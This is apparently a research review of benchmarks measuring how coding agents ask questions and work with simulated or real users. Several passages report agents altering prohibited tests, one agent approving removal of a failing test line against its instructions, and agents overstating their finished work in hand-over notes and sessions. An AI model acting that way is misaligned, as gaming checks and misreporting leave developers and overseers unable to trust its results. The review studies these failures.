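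Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents lack judgement about when to ask, not programming ability. The full-information results strongly support this for the database tasks. On the programming tasks, three of the four models still failed about a third of the time with full information, so they also had trouble with the programming itself. These models are older than those in the benchmarks from late 2026.

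### Training an agent to ask

If agents rarely ask questions because their training never rewarded it, different training should help. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward on practice tasks. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a registered gap and lost 0.1 points for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

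The points for each question encourage a model to ask even when it is unsure that the question is relevant. If p is the probability that a question is relevant, the expected reward for asking it is 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 25%. With an equal reward and penalty, p would have had to be above 50%, and a model that started out asking few good questions might have learned to stop asking.

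| Measure on held-out tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Databases: Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Databases: tasks passed | 11% | 24% |
| Programming: Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Programming: tasks passed | 1% | 7% |

Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other kind, though by less. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general ability to notice uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. That is plausible, but the same simulated user judged the questions in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what sort of question that judge accepts. Testing it with a different simulated user or with people would show how much. Each kind also had only 30 held-out tasks, so the six-point improvement in programming amounts to about two tasks.

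### With nobody to ask, a simulated user, or full information

Similar comparisons in the later benchmarks suggest that missing information matters far more in some tasks than in others. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents fully completed, with three attempts allowed in *HiL-Bench*. Dashes mark conditions without a comparable figure.

| Benchmark and model | Nobody to ask | Simulated user | Full information |
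|---|---|---|---|
| *HiL-Bench* programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| *PersonaCodeBench*, GPT-6 Luna | – | 19% | 20% |
| *SWE-CoWork*, GPT-6 Astra | – | 7.9% | 7.9% |

*SWE-Clar* comes closest to what a designer of tasks that require collaboration would want, because agents rarely succeed without the simulated client, often succeed with it, and do better still when given all the requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6 without the client, 49 with it, and 75 with all the requirements, so the conversation closed 62% of the gap ((49 − 6)/(75 − 6)).

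Claude Opus 4.6 closed only about 14% of the corresponding gap on the *HiL-Bench* programming tasks. The difference may have as much to do with the instructions as with the models. In *SWE-Clar*, the agent must finish asking questions before it writes any code, and it is told to clarify critical details such as the program's inputs and outputs. The client also answers broad questions. In *HiL-Bench*, the agent has to notice on its own, while working, that something is missing. A separate stage for questions might therefore help agents a good deal, although nobody has compared the two procedures on the same tasks.

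### Why knowing the requirements isn't always enough

*SWE-CoWork* places the agent in a simulated company and gives it one of 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase. The agent starts with a hand-over note of about 200 words and has eight hours, according to the German trade article *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can message its 26 colleagues and consult a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes. The requirements for an assignment are spread across six colleagues on average, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files.

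GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour, but it passed every test in only 8 of its 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for new behaviour and passed every test in 7 assignments. None of the other nine models passed every test in more than one assignment.

To find out whether missing information was the obstacle, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, complete requirements at the start. Both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither completed any more assignments.

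If each assignment had five independent parts and the agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would complete about 10% of assignments (0.63⁵), close to the real figure. Raising its success on each part to 79% should then triple its completion rate to 31%, so it is surprising that completions didn't rise at all. The extra tests it passed must have been in assignments where something else still failed.

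The colleagues' information was therefore useful, but lacking it wasn't the main reason assignments stayed unfinished. The larger problem seems to be keeping track of many requirements until all of them work. In Xuan's analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 lost requirements at each stage. It sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

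The agent also failed to correctly implement many of the requirements it did obtain. It had known the requirement in 56% of the failed tests that the analysis could link to one. In its hand-over note, it reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them, nearly a third, failed their tests.

These detailed figures cover one model, whose behaviour was classified by a second model. The completion score is strict, since failing one test out of many counts the same as submitting nothing. A human colleague might help by checking the work against a list of requirements, but the benchmark doesn't test this. The completion scores show that the tasks are very hard for agents, but not that a person's information would make them solvable.

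DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned roughly 2% of the requirements they held. Its completion rate was near zero, similar to those of models that did ask, so the number of completed assignments alone doesn't show that they failed for different reasons.

### Separating what an agent understands from what it builds

An agent can also ask a good question, receive a correct answer and misunderstand it. *SWE-Clar* tests for this directly. Once the agent finishes talking to the client, the evaluator freezes the conversation and starts two runs from it. In one, the agent builds the software, and in the other it answers about five questions on what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The runs have to be separate because the questions could remind the agent of something it had missed.

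A judge model gives each answer a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, and the software passes only if it meets every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both, with 87.5% for its answers and 67% for its software. Claude Opus 5 completed 63% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60%. Each margin of error is about nine points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Among the nine models, those that understood the requirements better also built more working software (a correlation of 0.89). When a model's answer about a requirement was correct, its code met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong.

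The models did not often misunderstand a clear answer. When questioned about the hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed, they got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong. More often, they seem to have failed to obtain a requirement, or to have understood it and then written faulty code.

These tasks are more closely based on commercial work than most. Each original job paid at least $4,000 in total, and Li and colleagues took the requirements from discussions between clients and freelancers. They defend the early question stage on the grounds that 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of those conversations. They admit that the timing of the messages doesn't show when the freelancers began writing code.

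GPT-6 Astra, which had the top score, also identified the requirements in the original conversations and helped write the acceptance tests and reference solutions. Two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency, and alternative correct solutions also passed the tests. Still, the model may be better at meeting requirements that it interpreted itself, which could explain a small lead.

### Users with changing demands

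In *HiL-Bench* and *SWE-Clar*, the agent has to ask for what it needs, but in *PersonaCodeBench* the user brings up new requirements as the work progresses, as a real client might after seeing a first version. The public version has 100 tasks, with 186 added requirements in total. For example, a first-time contributor might ask the agent to keep its patch separate from existing changes and report its test results accurately, and a shop owner might say they can't install software. To pass, the agent must produce working code and meet every added requirement.

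GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 48%. In some failures, the code worked but the agent delivered it poorly. In one session, a manager asked for a list of actions a user could take and the visible result of each. The program passed its tests, but the agent reported only that its checks had succeeded. In another, a shop owner wanted to be able to undo the changes. The agent tested its undo script and left the project with none of the changes in place.

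Telling the agent all the added requirements at the start made almost no difference. GPT-6 Luna passed 20% of the tasks this way, and 19% when the user revealed the requirements gradually. We would expect this if the user always raises every requirement eventually, because the agent then doesn't have to discover any. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can meet a user's requirements, but provides little evidence of whether they can discover them.

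Removing all the added requirements raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate to 45%. Part of that gain arises because Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve in their original form but failed with the added requirements, then measured the effect on the same model. As with *CentaurEval*, this selection lowers that model's score before the experiment begins. Other models weren't used to select the tasks, so their results are better evidence that the added requirements are difficult. Wang and colleagues also count technical errors and tasks that never ran as failures, which lowers some scores further.

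### Help that the agent could have managed without

*HAS-Bench* varies how much authority the simulated user has, from full automation, where the agent works alone, through an equal partnership, to human-driven work, where the agent only assists. Wu and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of contribution: clarifying the request, giving feedback on intermediate results, and controlling risky actions.

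In one example outside programming, a customer wanted to move a booking to the cheapest flight on the following day. Working alone, the agent kept the booking in business class without asking which cabin the customer wanted, and made the change without permission. As an equal partner, it asked, learned that economy was fine, and got approval before making the change. When the user took the lead, the agent also succeeded, but the conversation took 50% more turns.

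GPT-4.1 passed 39.1% of the coding tasks alone and 52.2% as an equal partner, a gain equal to about a fifth of the tasks it had failed alone. When the simulated user volunteered information without waiting for questions, the pass rate reached 63.5%, and the gain over working alone rose to two-fifths of those failures. The agent could use the extra information, which again suggests that it wasn't asking for enough.

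But its solo pass rate is far above the 5% limit that *HiL-Bench* and *CentaurEval* use, so many of these tasks don't require a person. GPT-4.1 is also fairly old, and current agents can probably solve more of the tasks alone, which leaves less room for help.

The most useful kind of help and the best time to give it varied across Wu and colleagues' six problem patterns. Across all six subject areas in the benchmark, an equal partnership recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed alone. Giving the human even more authority brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse.

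### Colleagues who must act or approve

A simulated colleague can also have authority or abilities that the agent lacks. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) applies this idea to general office work. Each of its 56 tasks is a nine-hour day in a company with 15 simulated colleagues, and includes a project with steps that only those colleagues can complete. The agent cannot finish the project alone, however skilled it is, so this is required cooperation in nearly the strict sense used in the planning literature.

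A day counts as solved only if the agent meets all its responsibilities and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The best agents can therefore coordinate much work that depends on other people, at least when those people are simulated and the work isn't a large programming project.

Agents are less reliable when a rule makes a task harder to finish. In *SWE-CoWork*, 94 assignments explicitly prohibited changing the existing tests, and agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them.

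*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which uses scripted teammates to put agents under pressure. In one scenario, a test is blocking a team's release of a word puzzle. The release owner wants Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching the test off, although the agent's instructions forbid changing the tests. The release owner mentions that the team did this once before and nobody noticed.

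Claude at first refused to disable the test, explaining that this would leave the puzzle checker with no tests. The release owner then proposed removing only the failing line. Claude approved this on the condition that the rest of the test kept running, and the release owner merged the change. The change would not have affected any players, and the failing check was faulty, so many real teams might have made the same decision. But the instructions allowed no exceptions, and Claude failed the task by accepting a smaller violation as a compromise.

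## How simulated users and benchmark tasks compare with real developers

Experiments with simulated users are cheap to repeat, but the results apply to real developers only if the simulated users behave like them and the tasks resemble their work. The most direct comparisons of real and simulated users come from customer service, where researchers have run the same tasks with both. Evidence about how realistic the coding tasks are comes mainly from records of developers' sessions with coding agents.

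### The same tasks with real and simulated customers

*τ-bench*, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, tests whether an agent can handle requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave that role to 451 people, who covered each of the 165 tasks three times, and then to 31 models. The agent always used GPT-5.2.

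The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulated customer. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people, probably because those models had trouble following the instructions for a complicated role.

A smaller study found that simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the shop tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The tasks ranged from ones the agent had never solved in five simulated runs to ones it had always solved. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never solved in simulation,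 but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation.

These errors partly cancel out in the agent's average, which was 45.2% with American participants and 50% in simulation. The typical gap at a given level of difficulty was larger, at 15 points. Some of that gap may be chance, because the same five runs were used to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run fails all five runs 33% of the time, so a score of zero in simulation is weak evidence that a real team would fail.

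An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Longer, politer and more careful than people

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison outside customer service. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on maths problems or documents, and then had a model play the same users. The table compares the real users with GPT-4o's simulations of them.

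| Behaviour | Simulated user | Real people | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 1.0% | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 49.0% | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages containing a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Average message length in maths tutoring | 90 words | 16 words | Dou and colleagues |

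Simulated customers also tended to give full details at once, and they were less likely than people to blame the agent when a conversation went badly. An agent that interacts only with such users gets little practice with vague or impatient ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

People also make more mistakes than simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged that the user alone had caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with an AI system's help, found that results with a simulated user were much better than those people and AI achieved together, because the simulator couldn't reproduce human errors. Training the simulator on real conversations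 brought its results closer to people's.

Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some behaviors improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. That trial covered only 50 tasks and one model.

### Whether the ranking of models changes

Both customer-service studies compared people and simulators using one main agent, so they cannot show whether simulated users rank competing agents incorrectly. Dou and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing average ratings from real and simulated conversations, grouped by model and by type of problem or document. This gave 27 groups per task. The correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of each person's habits and,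 for writing, their preferences.

Those correlations are fairly high, but in the writing task people rated all the models about equally except for two weak ones. A simulator could get a high correlation on that task mainly by giving those two low ratings, which wouldn't help anyone choose between the good ones.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used simulated developers to rank five models on 58 tasks. It compared the result with Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions with coding agents, and found that the two rankings disagreed on one of ten pairs of models. The leaderboard of *SWE-Together* (2026), which also uses simulated developers, disagreed with Agent Arena on two pairs. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that simulated developers rank models as real ones do, because the comparisons cover only five models and the rankings use different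 tasks.

Rankings from tests without users may be less reliable. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites Copilot Arena, which collects developers' preferences between models during their daily work. Those preferences differ substantially from rankings on static benchmarks.

### Simulating a particular developer

No published study appears to have run the same coding tasks from start to finish with both live developers and simulated ones. Researchers have instead tested whether a simulator can reproduce what a developer said in a recorded session.

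A developer's messages respond to what one particular agent did. For example, if a developer told the old agent not to commit its changes so early, it makes no sense to repeat that message to a new agent that doesn't commit early. Kim and colleagues therefore extract the outcomes the developer wanted, the criteria for accepting them, and the conditions under which the developer raised each one. After every turn by the new agent, the simulator checks which conditions hold and writes a suitable reply.

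Kim and colleagues tested their simulator on 89 recorded sessions. At each point where the developer had replied, the simulator wrote its own reply, and another model rated how similar the two were in content and style. Their simulator scored 53.2 out of 100, slightly above the 51.3 of the *SWE-Together* simulator, which works from a script of the developer's actual messages. A model given only the developer's goals scored 26.3.

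A second test compared two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that the developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. If a simulated developer is realistic, the version told to avoid them should do better, since it needs less correction. With Kim and colleagues' simulator, that version won 66.3% of the comparisons. With the three other simulators, it won 51% to 56%, which was not significantly better than chance.

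The simulator given only the goals made at least one request too early in 77.5% of its sessions. In 96.1% of its sessions, the scripted simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real developer had stepped in, often because no line in its script fitted the new situation. Even Kim and colleagues' simulator asked for work the developer had never requested in about half of its sessions.

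Simulated users may predict when a developer will object more accurately than what the objection will be. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulator on 790 moments from five AI researchers' sessions. The simulator was good at predicting whether the researcher had corrected the agent, with an F1 score (calculated like Ask-F1) of 0.906, but was worse at identifying the exact preference behind the correction.

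Developers can also judge simulations of themselves. Kim and colleagues had 16 people read replays of their own sessions. The participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Three complained that their simulated version kept insisting on something they would have let go.

### Which results survive a biased simulator

A simulated user that is too polite or too talkative cannot affect the finding that a task is unsolvable without certain information, because that finding comes from comparing two conditions that involve no user. In *HiL-Bench*, for example, models passed almost no tasks when they had nobody to ask, but passed most of them when given full information.

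The finding that agents ask too few questions is also fairly reliable, because an agent that never asks fails before the simulated user's behaviour can affect the result. The finding is less reliable for agents that give up after the simulator wrongly rejects a reasonable question.

How much a partner helps is much less certain. Suppose a task has four missing requirements, and the agent passes only if it learns all of them. If a simulated user conveys each one 90% of the time, the team passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A real colleague, who is busy and sometimes misremembers, might convey each one 75% of the time, which would cut the pass rate by about half, to 32%.

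A simulator can also understate the benefit of human collaboration. In the *ELABORATION* experiment, students were much better than o1-mini at finding errors in a model's code. A real colleague may also notice a problem that the simulator's instructions don't mention.

The bias may affect some agents more than others, which could change how models rank. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where all the developer's requests were relevant from the start, but fourth on tasks where some requests arose only because of events during the session. A simulator that reveals every request at once turns the second kind of task into the first, so it would rank GPT-6 Sol too high.

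Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For tasks that require collaboration, these human runs would be most useful for estimating how much of the missing information real people pass on.

### What developers ask for

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, JetBrains researchers Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions from the everyday work of people who use the company's code editors, which have built-in coding agents. About half (50.9%) contained a single message from the developer, and a third contained at least three. Opening messages averaged 31 words, compared with 195 for an issue in SWE-bench.

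A language model sorted the messages into 16 types. Bug fixes (25.9%) and new features (18.9%) together made up less than half of the messages, compared with 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Developers also asked the agent to explain code, plan changes, review work, refactor and run commands, and they often switched between types of request within a session. The proportions are approximate, since three models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels and nobody checked them against a full set of human labels.

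A single-agent test may be a reasonable model of the conversation in the sessions with one message, though the developer may have edited the code by hand afterward. It is a poor model of the longer sessions.

Slinko and colleagues then applied the same classifier to samples of 1,000 sessions from three public collections. The share of sessions with three or more messages was 52% in SpecStory, 59% in DataClaw and 70% in SWE-chat. In those longer sessions, DataClaw users mostly gave short instructions to run things, while SWE-chat users mostly ran things and planned. SpecStory was closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that designers should say whose work they are imitating. For the same reason, although students gave *CentaurEval* good marks for realism, those marks are little evidence of how well its tasks match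 the work of professional developers.

### Reshaping benchmark tasks

Slinko and colleagues propose *SWE-TaskFlow*, a method that keeps a benchmark's code and tests but changes the conversation. A language model splits each issue into three messages that together contain every original requirement and nothing new. The method can also insert up to three questions about how the existing code works. Before accepting a question, it runs a script to confirm that the code supports the answer.

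To measure how closely the result matches real sessions, they compare three distributions: the number of messages per session (L), the types of request (T) and the transitions from one type to the next (R). For each one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the real distribution P and the benchmark's distribution Q is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The overall score is:

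$$S_k = 1-\text{JSD}(P_k,Q_k), \qquad \text{TFAS} = 100\times(S_L\times S_T\times S_R)^{1/3}$$

The TaskFlow Alignment Score (TFAS) was computed against JetBrains sessions with at least three messages, so the original one-message tasks score zero. Splitting those tasks gives component values of 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, for a score of 59.6. Adding well-placed questions raises the score to 77.8.

In a pilot by Slinko and colleagues, four models attempted 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks three times in each format. Splitting the work into steps roughly doubled the cost. The success rate rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro would make any real difference look smaller.

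Still, the result fits the experiments with *RealCLI* and *PersonaCodeBench*, where revealing the requirements gradually also made little difference. A more realistic conversation doesn't make a person necessary if the agent eventually gets all the requirements. The messages in *SWE-TaskFlow* are also fixed in advance, so nobody reacts to the agent's work. It excludes questions the code can't answer, such as why a team chose a particular design, but a task that requires collaboration would give the person this kind of knowledge.

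### What people contribute in recorded sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up most of the data, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of prompts, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

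Users often pushed back on the agent, but a language model still rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Correcting the agent therefore seems to be an ordinary part of getting work done.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, to find out why developers object. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work, and used GPT-5.4 to label one or more causes for each. The last column is an interpretation of what the developer's message probably added.

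| Apparent cause | Share of episodes | Probable contribution of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | A repeated instruction |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.9% | Unknown |
| The instruction was unclear or incomplete | 15.4% | A missing requirement |
| The agent acted before examining the project properly | 11.1% | Often a fact that the agent could have found |
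| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.5% | A limit on the task |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.3% | A reminder |
| The agent's default habits overrode an instruction | 2.4% | A repeated preference |

In one episode, a developer gave an incomplete instruction, asking for "pagination". The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, but the developer wanted numbered pages. Only the developer could clarify which kind was meant, although the agent could have asked before writing any code.

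Missing requirements explain at least 15% of the corrections and at most about 42%, which assumes that every episode with an unknown cause involved a missing requirement. These limits are rough because the cause labels matched human experts' labels only 72% of the time. The most common cause was an agent failing to act on information it already had. A more obedient agent would have avoided these corrections without any new information from the developers.

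Some of the missing requirements didn't exist when the session began. In 23 of the 58 tasks that Kim and colleagues used for their ranking, the developer made at least one request only because of something that happened during the session, such as a failed test. A full-information condition would have to state these requests in advance, as instructions for events that might never occur.

Developers also supply observations. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that part of an interface worked when the developer could see that it didn't. These are the closest cases in these records to failure localisation with a human observer. But in many of them, an agent could have made the same observation by opening the program.

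### Approval without visible review

Approval is harder to study because a log may record that somebody accepted a change but not what they checked. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same periods. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those a person had written with an AI agent had no comment or review from anyone except the author and automated tools, compared with 19.8% of those written by people alone.

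The difference was greatest for newcomers, people who had written none of a project's existing code. When they used AI, 87% of their merged pull requests had no outside feedback, and merging took 0.18 days on average. Without AI, 23% had no outside feedback, and merging took 3.68 days.

Gao and colleagues didn't analyse the reasons, but they suspect that people use AI for easier changes, which need less discussion. The developers may also have reviewed the agent's work in their own editors, which the study couldn't measure. Of the merged pull requests that agents submitted under their own accounts, fewer than 2% lacked human feedback, perhaps partly because comments from the person directing the agent counted as outside feedback in these cases. Most of these projects still needed someone with the authority to accept the change, even if that person's judgement added little.

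### Why logs cannot prove that help was necessary

If a developer corrects an agent after two minutes and the task succeeds, a log of the session doesn't show whether the agent would have found the mistake itself after five. Tang and colleagues could see how an episode was resolved in only 9.3% of cases. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The 3% figure may understate how often agents would correct themselves, because a developer who objects quickly gives the agent no chance to do so.

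Logs also miss some of the help that people give. A developer may rewrite a faulty function without telling the agent, or put an essential fact in the opening message, where it looks like part of the task. People also choose which tasks to give to agents, and may withhold the ones they expect an agent to fail, which could be those where human knowledge matters most.

More data won't remove these problems. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions from GitHub, nearly all with the Copilot agent, but none has a matching session in which the developer stayed silent. SWE-chat and SpecStory are also limited to developers willing to make their sessions public.

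Recorded sessions are more useful as material for an experiment. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes SessionFarmer, which combines the requirements a developer revealed over several related conversations into one complete description for an agent working alone. An evaluator could give some agents that description and others only the developer's opening request, and let each try several times. If agents nearly always failed with the opening request and usually succeeded with the full description, the developer's later messages must have contained information the agents needed.
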